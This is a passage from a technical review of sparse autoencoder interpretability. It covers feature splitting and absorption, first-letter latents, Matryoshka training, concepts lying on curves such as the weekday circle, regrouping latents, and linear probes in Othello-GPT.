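In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example that Anthropic's researchers found in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. A reader could recover the original concept by joining the three with "or", but nothing in the dictionary shows which latents belong together.

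A larger dictionary can split a concept into hundreds of fragments. Zhang and colleagues took the tokens that a dictionary of about 4,000 latents assigned to each first letter, then searched a dictionary of 65,000 for latents with at least half of their tokens in that set. With 40 latents active per token, the median number of fragments per letter was 579, and together these covered only 75% of the original set.

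Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. To find which latents add new information, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that was missing. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the rebuilt vector contains it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". So a concept without its own latent in a small dictionary may be missing altogether rather than included in a broader latent.

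Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary at once, as combinations would. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random guessing.

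This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share directions with those in smaller ones, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and "famous German scientist" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein. The latent for the Android operating system had "Californian cities" among its parts, which looks more like an association than a component.

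Splitting can continue for a very long time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) considers a dictionary with unlimited latents. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing at that input can rebuild it equally well with less total activation. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for each ray of data, where a ray is a line leading outward from the autoencoder's constant vector. Inputs very close to the constant vector need no latent. The nine coloured shapes lie on nine rays, so a tenth latent would add nothing. Real activation vectors lie on far more rays than any dictionary has latents.

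### Absorption

Feature absorption leaves gaps in a broad latent. For example, a dictionary may have one latent that appears to mean "starts with s" and another for the word "short", while the first stays inactive on "short". Anyone who used the first latent to find words starting with "s" would miss "short" without realizing it.

The arithmetic is the same as for blue squares, except that absorption needs no extra latents. Let u be the direction for "starts with s" and v a perpendicular direction for what else distinguishes "short", both of length 1. The activation vector for "short" is u + v. With one latent for u and one for v, the total activation is 2. If the second latent points along u + v instead, it can rebuild the vector alone with an activation of 1.41, and the "s" latent activates only for other words that start with "s". This works because "short" always starts with "s", so v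 never occurs without u. But if the six-latent dictionary turned its "square" latent towards "blue", it would rebuild red squares badly.

Training can get there in small steps. Suppose the "short" latent turns from v towards v + εu. The total activation for "short" is then √(1 + ε²) + 1 − ε, which falls steadily from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.41 at ε = 1. So from the first step, the penalty pushes the dictionary away from having both latents active.

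Dorrell credits Chanin and colleagues, who described absorption in 2024, with showing that it lowers the loss in such cases, and derives it from a more general condition. The setting is an idealised autoencoder with the ReLU loss and an encoder that always finds the best code. Take any two latents that are each sometimes inactive. Let θ be the angle between their directions, z₂ the second latent's activation on an input, and m its average activation. In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

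z₂/m − 1

on inputs where the first latent is inactive.

For "blue" and "square" in the six-latent dictionary, m is 1/3. Among objects that are not blue, z₂ is either 0 or 1, so the range runs from −1 to 2. The directions are perpendicular, so −cos θ is 0 and the pair meets the condition. For "starts with s" and "short", the second latent is always inactive when the first is inactive, so the only possible value is −1. Then cos θ must be 1, so the two latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have separate latents for a broad concept and a narrower concept inside it.

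This condition does not depend on the penalty's weight, λ, so in the idealised case any penalty, however small, rules out the pair. This is a preference in training rather than a restriction, because the autoencoder's form still allows both latents.

Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one latent for each breed. Absorption keeps a "dog" latent, but it represents only dogs whose breed has no latent. If the dictionary has no latent for labradors, the optimal "dog" latent turns slightly towards the labrador direction, which merges part of the narrower concept into the broader one.

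Dorrell checked the condition on a ReLU autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The test is fairly easy to pass, since a single input that strongly activates the narrower latent without the broader one can be enough. But the same autoencoder violated the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, which it had not seen in training. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active nearly everywhere, including wherever a latent for "as" or "like" was active. So a dictionary can contain nested latents on new data even though training removed them on the training data.

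### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely the latents of 36 autoencoders match simple human concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The concepts were the 26 possible first letters of a token, and the test used 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. The autoencoders were ReLU and Top-K designs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, each at six levels of sparsity. A linear probe identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the activation vectors contained this information in a form that a latent could use.

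To compare concepts with latents, they used formal concept analysis, a method for organising tables that record which objects have which attributes. A formal concept consists of a set of objects and a set of attributes. The objects are all those that have every one of the attributes, and the attributes are all those that the objects share. Here the objects are tokens, and a token has an attribute if it activates the corresponding latent. For a human concept C, let f(C) be the latents that are active on every token in C, and let g(f(C)) be all the tokens that activate every one of those latents. A conjunction of latents can express C exactly only if

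g(f(C)) = C

This is the test for CLUSTER/2 from the previous section, with latents in place of attributes. Formal concepts, ordered from narrow to broad, form a lattice, where a narrow concept can lie directly below several broader ones, unlike in a tree.

Real latents almost always miss a few tokens, so Zhang and colleagues counted a latent as covering a letter if it was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Because each covering latent misses different tokens, the conjunction of all of them still fell below 70% coverage in 84% of cases for Top-K and 99% for ReLU. They therefore matched each letter with the single covering latent that was active on the fewest tokens.

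By this method, only 5% of the 936 pairings of an autoencoder and a letter gave a good match, meaning that at least 70% of the tokens the latent was active on began with the letter. Choosing the latent with the best F1 score instead also gave 5%. In the most common case (55%), the latent was active on nearly all the tokens beginning with its letter and didn't cover any other letter this fully, but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with its letter. Most letters' latents seemed to represent "this letter near the start", as with the "b" latent and "getBean". Depending on the letter, they were active on 25–90% of the tokens with the letter in second position, but on only 3–27% of those with it in neither of the first two positions.

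Because the probe succeeded, the form of the latents probably did not cause the mismatch. A latent can draw the same kind of boundary as a probe, but nothing in its training restricts it to the first letter. The concept "near the start" may be more useful for reconstructing the vectors.

The dictionaries also reorganised human hierarchies. Every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", and Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 nested pairs of concepts like this. The matching latents were nested in the same way in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, the dictionary had merged both concepts into one latent, as one dictionary did with "wa" and "w". In 29%, neither latent's tokens lay within the other's. For instance, the prefix "tw" matched the latent for "w" rather than one nested inside the latent for "t", because "tw" also has a "w" near the start.

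Starting from the latents gave better results. In 70% of the tested pairs where a narrow latent lay within a broader one active on under 1% of tokens, the narrow concept was a kind of the broader one. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay within one for news media. Dorrell's result excludes only strict nesting, and Zhang and colleagues required only 70% of the narrower latent's tokens to lie within the broader one, so the two results are compatible.

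### Absorption as overlap

The letter study also changes the usual account of absorption, in which a narrow concept takes over part of a broad one that contains it. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe correctly classified its first letter, the letter's own latents were inactive, and another active latent supplied much of the letter's direction. They found 7,067 latents that absorbed tokens. None of these lay within the letter's latent, and about half of their tokens did not begin with the letter.

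In one dictionary, the latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens that begin with "s". One other latent accounted for 306 of them, including "stasis" and "STOR". It also responded to "estanding" and "RestController", so it appears to detect "st" anywhere in a token. The two concepts, "s near the start" and "st anywhere", overlap, but neither contains the other. For tokens that fit both, the dictionary uses the more specific "st" latent.

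The calculation with "short" only partly explains this case, because it assumed that the narrow latent is never active outside the broad concept. If a latent for "st" turned towards "s near the start", the reconstruction error on "RestController" would increase, which would offset at least part of the reduction in loss on "stasis".

In a Top-K autoencoder, competition between latents has a more direct effect. With k = 20, the letter's latent had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where only a narrower latent was active, so a ReLU rule applied to the same scores would have kept it. It was inactive because other latents scored higher. Raising k removes most of the absorption but brings a different problem, as these averages for the Top-K dictionaries with 65,000 latents show:

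| | k = 40 | k = 160 | k = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the letter's latent is active when a narrower one is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Share of the letter's tokens with only a narrower latent active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Letters for which this latent covers at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| F1 score of the latent for its letter | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At k = 640 the gaps are gone, but the latent responds to about nine letters. The best setting in the table gives an F1 score of only 0.55. A smaller dictionary, with 4,000 latents and k = 40, captured this concept better, with a score of 0.68.

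### Which conjunctions of latents have a meaning

If latents are often fragments or overlaps, combining them may reveal concepts that none of them captures alone. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens that activated both latents and 30 that did not, and wrote a short rule to separate them. In a separate query, it applied the rule to new tokens without access to the examples.

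The rules worked well, with an F1 score above 0.7, for 37 of the 120 pairs. Of these, 14 were plain conjunctions. For instance, a latent for names from the ancient world and one for words meaning "old" were both active on words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In 16 cases, the overlap captured only part of what the two latents had in common. The other seven were unexpected, such as a latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs of arranging and sorting, which overlapped on verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete" although the model had identified nothing in common between them.

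Six overlaps had no describable pattern, including one from a pair of latents that were active together 18 times as often as chance, so frequent joint activity is a poor guide to meaning. The model's ratings were also a poor guide, since it rated the overlap as capturing what the latents shared in 38% of the successful cases and 37% of the others. Rules of the form "the first latent but not the second" almost never gave a usable concept, with only 1–4% scoring above 0.7.

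Conjunctions that people would choose did less well. No autoencoder had a single latent for "begins with a space and a capital letter", and a combination of the best latents for the two parts passed 0.7 in 36% of autoencoders. This seems at odds with the calculation for blue squares because that calculation involved only two properties, while a real token has many more. A latent for one word and its translations combines dozens of properties and saves more activation than a latent for two properties of spelling. Training can therefore produce many conjunctions and still leave out most of those a person would look for.

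### Concepts that extend across an image

Image models divide a picture into patches and produce an activation vector for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace some fragmentation in such models to the way the loss treats patches. The loss sums a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty computed separately for each patch, so shuffling the patches together with their codes would not change the total. It therefore does not favour one latent that covers a whole lawn over two that split the lawn's patches at random. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that the concepts in each patch are independent of those in neighbouring patches.

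Real activations do not fit this assumption. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation vector better than the same number of random patches from the same picture did. Mencattini and colleagues built an autoencoder that splits each code into a smooth part and a local part. The loss encourages neighbouring patches to share the smooth part, while the local part is for edges and small objects. This autoencoder recovered known concepts better than ordinary designs did in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, its latents covered regions more completely, but it lost some accuracy on fine detail.

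The synthetic comparison favours the new design because the data had the smooth, local structure that the design assumes. The ordinary autoencoder ignores neighbouring patches partly because nothing in it favours such structure, and partly because its encoder sees one patch at a time and must give identical vectors identical codes wherever they occur. The new design both favours this structure and lets the encoder use neighbouring patches, so the results do not show which change matters more.

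### Predicting joint effects from single latents

People who interpret a dictionary one latent at a time usually hope that latents combine additively. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this for effects on a model's output. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents from the activation vector and measured a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They then predicted the result for new subsets by adding up the effects of individual latents.

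Across six behaviours in each of three language models, the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of latents raised it to 0.996 and helped in all 18 settings. So the effects of removing latents mostly add up, at least for simple behaviours. Individual effects were less reliable for steering, where researchers add latents' directions to change what a model does. In a steering test on MMLU-Pro, a question set, pair terms raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Additive effects are weak evidence that latents match human concepts, because the effect of a "blue square" latent could also add neatly to the others.

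Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that putting adjectives before a noun switches off some of the noun's latents, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. They put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically, 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

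Absorption could explain this if "yellow shovel" had a latent of its own, but Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in autoencoders designed to reduce absorption. The network may also be responsible, since it can represent "shovel" differently after "yellow". Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers, and their scores on the noun were mostly near zero, not strongly negative. In synthetic data with 70 known concepts, where adding one concept did not alter another, wide enough autoencoders kept the original latents. Sparse training therefore does not inevitably cause the loss, though the experiment cannot show how much of it comes from the dictionary and how much from the network.

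### Changing the objective

Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, tries to protect broad latents by changing the loss. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how it works. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

The first reconstruction, x̂₁, uses only a small group of latents at the start of the dictionary. Each later reconstruction uses a larger group that includes the previous one, and the last uses the whole dictionary.

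Suppose that the first group contains the latent for "starts with s", while the latent for "short" comes later. If the "s" latent is inactive on "short", the first reconstruction misses the entire vector u + v, for a squared error of 2. If it is active at strength 1, the error is only 1. This reduction in error can now outweigh the added activation. Similarly, if the latents for the six colours and shapes come first, they already reconstruct every object, so a later latent for "blue square" would not improve the reconstruction.

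Martin-Linares and Ling report that on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption, splitting and composition than other designs and reconstructed the vectors about as well. These autoencoders change only the loss, not the form of a latent, so this is good evidence that the failures come largely from preferences built into the loss. However, some latents are still redundant or composed, and different training runs still find different latents.

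Other kinds of fragmentation come from restrictions on the autoencoder's activations, so a new loss cannot remove them. A Top-K autoencoder that is already using all K latents cannot activate more for "yellow" without dropping others, whatever the noun. If activations cannot be negative, an autoencoder also needs two latents for a quantity that varies in both directions. Dorrell describes pairs of latents with opposite directions in Gemma 2 that disappeared when researchers allowed negative activations.

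Matryoshka training also favors the concepts that reduce reconstruction error most, which tend to be common ones. A broad but rare concept (deception may be one) could end up in the last group with its narrower forms. Latents in that group are trained only on the full reconstruction, so the narrower ones can absorb the broad concept as before.

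## Concepts that lie on curves and surfaces

Most of the concepts so far are either present or absent, or vary only in strength. Others have ordered values, such as temperatures, which run from cold to hot, and days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. A single direction can represent how strongly a concept is present, but not a cycle, because moving along a straight line never leads back to the start.

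A concept can occupy a curve or a surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Usha Bhalla and colleagues took activation vectors from layer 19 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that differed mainly in one value. Temperatures formed a line, days of the week a circle and years a helix. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. Researchers call these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the term may not strictly apply, because nobody knows whether real representations are smooth in the mathematical sense.

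They model an activation vector x as an "additive mixture of manifolds":

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts i that are present

Here mᵢ is the value of concept i, and fᵢ(mᵢ) is the point in activation space for that value. The vector for "a warm Tuesday" would be a point on the temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which each concept's shape is a ray from the origin. Then mᵢ only determines how far along the ray the point lies, and the formula becomes a sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use the more general model as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

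### Two dictionaries for the week

Suppose the weekday part of the vector lies on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days following at intervals of 51.4 degrees. An autoencoder could have one latent for each day, with a direction d that points at that day. The directions of neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, so a ReLU latent with the score 2.66 × (d · x) − 1.66 has an activation of 1 on its own day and 0 on every other. Together, the latents reconstruct all seven days exactly.

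Another autoencoder could use four latents without offsets, pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each axis needs two latents because activations cannot be negative. Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), activates the first latent at 0.62 and the third at 0.78.

| | One latent per day | Two latents per axis |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 7 | 4 |
| Active latents, average over the days | 1 | 1.86 |
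| Total activation, average over the days | 1 | 1.27 |
| Halfway between Monday and Tuesday | Rebuilt vector a third too long | Exact |

If the dictionary has three latents to spare, a sparsity penalty favours the first solution. It is also easier to interpret, since people can name a latent for Tuesday more easily than the latent along (1, 0), which is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. But none of the seven latents indicates that the days form a cycle, or even that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. The activations would fit equally well if we shuffled the names of the days.

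The dictionary directions still reflect the order of the days. Monday's direction has a dot product of 0.62 with Tuesday's, −0.22 with Wednesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. Anyone who knew that these seven latents belonged together could work out the circle from these dot products, but the seven are hard to find in a dictionary of 32,000 latents.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found concepts that lie on curves. They grouped latents with similar dictionary directions in autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time and plotted the results. The plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the months. In GPT-2, a third group showed the years of the twentieth century.

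A group of latents can also span a plane because it mixes two separate concepts. Engels and colleagues therefore call a representation reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, as with latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how far each group was from both cases, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The score narrows the search greatly, but a person still has to look at the plots. Engels and colleagues could not say why they had found so few other interpretable examples.

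They also tested whether the circle affects a model's output, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and set the rest of that activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The plane they had assembled from Mistral's latents at layer 8 worked nearly as well there as one fitted specially to the task. When they applied both planes at layer 6, the assembled plane worked far better than the fitted one. So in this case, combining separate latents recovered a structure that the model uses to produce its answer.

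However, a model doesn't necessarily do its arithmetic on the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

### A ring or seven points

How much the seven-latent dictionary leaves out depends on whether points between the days have meaning. Engels and colleagues found the days at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, but "very early on Monday" moved the vector slightly towards Sunday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days in Llama. When they steered the model along this curve, its answers passed through the days in order, whereas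 steering along a straight line made the answers jump between days that were not neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues report similar results for other concepts. For example, as they moved the vector along the temperature curve, the model's descriptions changed smoothly from "freezing" to "burning".

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday case more closely and concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction that encoded time of day, outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

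Gupta and colleagues also explain why steering was smooth for Wurgaft and colleagues, who steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also tested more than 30,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, where the vectors fell into seven clusters after they subtracted the shift that the preceding words gave to all days alike.

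This is good evidence about weekdays, but we would expect separate states most for weekdays, since the language has exactly seven names for them. Gupta and colleagues did not test colours or temperatures. If weekdays are seven states, one latent per day describes them fairly well and omits only their order. For a concept that varies continuously, a set of narrow latents omits the order and also divides the range at points that may have no meaning.

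### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder "captures" a curved concept if a fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on the concept's shape to within some error ε. The group can have no more latents than the flat space containing the shape has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a helix.

They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose that the shape lies in a flat space of k dimensions and that k of the dictionary directions span this space. Let μ be the largest dot product, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

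μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the reconstruction error is at most λ, then an ideal decoder with this dictionary captures the shape with an error at most proportional to λ. The condition on μ means that directions outside the group cannot imitate those inside it. Any sparse code that rebuilds a point well must therefore put nearly all of its activation on the group.

Unlike a trained encoder, the ideal decoder searches for the best code and can use negative activations, so it needs only two latents to cover a circle. For a circle, the theorem also requires μ to be below 1/3, and neither weekday dictionary meets this condition. Neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, and the two latents on one axis have a dot product of −1. The theorem therefore describes what a well-spread dictionary would allow, and Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder differs from a real encoder.

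If a concept has more latents than necessary, each can cover only part of the shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They distinguish two forms. In shattering, each latent covers a patch that hardly overlaps with the others, as in the dictionary with one latent per day. In dilution, several latents are active at every point and the active set changes gradually along the shape, so the whole group is much larger than necessary.

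They first looked for these patterns in synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was the sum of points on four of the shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained Top-K autoencoders with 512 latents and with k ranging from 3 to 25. At low k, unrelated shapes shared latents. At intermediate k, compact groups of latents came closest to capturing the shapes, and at high k, many redundant latents were active. Their capture score peaked near k = 4. But four shapes of these kinds together vary in about ten dimensions, so four active latents cannot have fully captured all of them.

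The best k depends on how many concepts are present and how many dimensions each one needs, and nobody knows either number for a language model. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders of five designs on vectors from Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in the vectors. For each curved concept, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the latents selected so far could rebuild the shape. The score kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape needed. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute curved concepts.

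The individual latents were still often readable. Among those for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, and families of sparse latents divide that curve into pieces. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that are each active when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

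Bhalla and colleagues prove that making each dictionary entry a point on the curve, as SpaDE's prototypes are, doesn't avoid the problem when concepts add together. Each prototype must then sit near a whole activation vector, such as the one for a warm Tuesday, which lies on neither the weekday circle nor the temperature curve. Seven days and 20 temperatures would need about 140 prototypes, and none would represent Tuesday alone.

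### What larger dictionaries do with curves

Tiling uses up latents that could have gone to other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N latents among concepts. They assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a concept n latents reduces the loss on it to n^−β. A small β means the loss keeps falling slowly as a shape receives more latents.

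If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that the dictionary finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, the most common concept was curved, with a small β, and all the others were either on or off. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other latents were used to represent the curved one.

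Experiments on synthetic shapes had mixed results. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, ReLU autoencoders kept reducing the loss as they grew, with β at about 0.05, lower than any estimate of α that Michaud and colleagues consider. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at roughly two latents per dimension, which is four latents for a circle, as in the second weekday dictionary.

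The weekday example suggests why. If the concept is present at half strength, the latent for Monday has a score of 2.66 × 0.5 − 1.66 = −0.33 on Monday and stays off. At double strength, the latents for Sunday and Tuesday also turn on. The four latents without offsets don't have this problem, because their activations halve or double with the concept's strength. Engels and colleagues found that the strength of the weekday representation varies, which makes the second solution more plausible for real models.

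This is the best reason to doubt that curved concepts use up the latents in large dictionaries, but it may not hold for every design. Top-K latents without offsets respond to direction regardless of strength, so one latent per day still works. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, and they leave open what happens in real autoencoders.

### Reassembling the fragments

Bhalla and colleagues partly defend the autoencoders. They argue that if the rebuilt vectors are close to the originals, the codes and the dictionary together must preserve the shapes, so the regularity is broken up but not lost. In support, they found that individual latents from different autoencoders matched poorly, but the positions of points along a given curve matched closely across autoencoders.

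The argument is sound for concepts that account for much of the variation, but weaker for those that account for little. If an autoencoder explains 85% of the variation, a concept responsible for a thousandth of the total could lie entirely in the unexplained 15%, and the reconstruction score would not show that it was missing.

Even when the shape is there, someone has to work out which latents belong to it. Similar directions are an unreliable guide. They would group the latents of neighbouring weekdays in the first dictionary, but the four latents of the second are all perpendicular or opposite to one another. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

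exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active in general. Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j tend to be active together once all the other latents are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. An algorithm then collects latents with strong links of either sign into groups. Capture should give mostly positive links and shattering mostly negative ones, while dilution gives a mixture.

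In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three concepts clearly, but similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, the chance that one latent is active given that the other is, did about as well as the Ising model. When Bhalla and colleagues ran the method without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

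Reassembly can work, but when latents exclude each other it needs a lot of data. Suppose two latents are each active on one token in 10,000. If they were independent, they would both be active on about one token in 100 million. Never seeing them together in ten million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that they exclude each other, and latents for the pieces of a rare concept would look unrelated.

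The Ising model's description language is also limited, because it has terms only for pairs. If three latents followed the parity pattern from the conjunctive clustering example, every Jᵢⱼ would be zero and the method would miss the connection. Latents that tile a single curve should have pairwise dependencies, so this limit probably matters less here than the shortage of data.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) measures how well regrouping works and compares it with a design from *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The dictionary in that design consists of small blocks of directions. The sparsity rule limits the number of active blocks, and activations within a block can be negative, so one block with two directions can represent the whole weekday circle. In the image model InceptionV1, where separate neurons and latents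 respond to curves at different angles, Fel and colleagues found a single block that covered every angle.

Jerpelea and Ananthram used synthetic data with 128 known concepts, half of them curved. The table gives the average share of each concept's variation that the best latent, group or block recovered.

| Method | Concepts independent | Concepts tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
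| Latents regrouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents regrouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping recovers much of what single latents miss when the concepts are independent. It does worse when concepts often appear in the same input, because latents can then be active together without describing the same concept. The comparison somewhat favours blocks, which had as many directions as the most complicated shape needed. But concepts often occur together in real text, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide. Jerpelea and Ananthram had tried several ways of regrouping latents on real image models, including one like the Ising method, without much success.

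Bhalla and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own method, regrouping, which they call "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. Groups are also hardest to separate under dilution, the state in which the researchers found Llama's autoencoders.

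## How human labels and explanations limit what is found

Even when a method finds the right group of latents, somebody still has to recognise what the group represents. People do this in words, which are a second description language. The geometry of a probe or latent limits which sets of activation vectors it can pick out, and people's vocabulary limits which of those sets they test for or can name. A probe tests only the labels a researcher gives it. A latent has no label, so most readers know it only through a description written by a person or a language model.

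A missing word can easily look like a failure of geometry. The clearest example comes from a network that learned the board game Othello.

### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to the player's colour, so one move can change the colour of discs far away. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "A4", and never the board or the rules. In new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 0.02% for a version trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, so the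 network cannot simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activation vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. Their error rate on the untrained network was still more than 25%, so their accuracy did not come just from reconstructing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

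They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They adjusted its activation vectors until the nonlinear probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that the network used a simpler representation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes noticing that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. This would make more sense if the network tracked which discs belong to the current player rather than their colours, because it predicts moves for both sides and the same rules apply to each.

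In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives the error rate at the best layer. The two groups' figures for the same kind of probe differ, which may be because they tested their probes on different sets of positions.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
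|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same error rate, 0.5%, for a separately trained Othello-GPT.

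### Why colour needed a nonlinear probe

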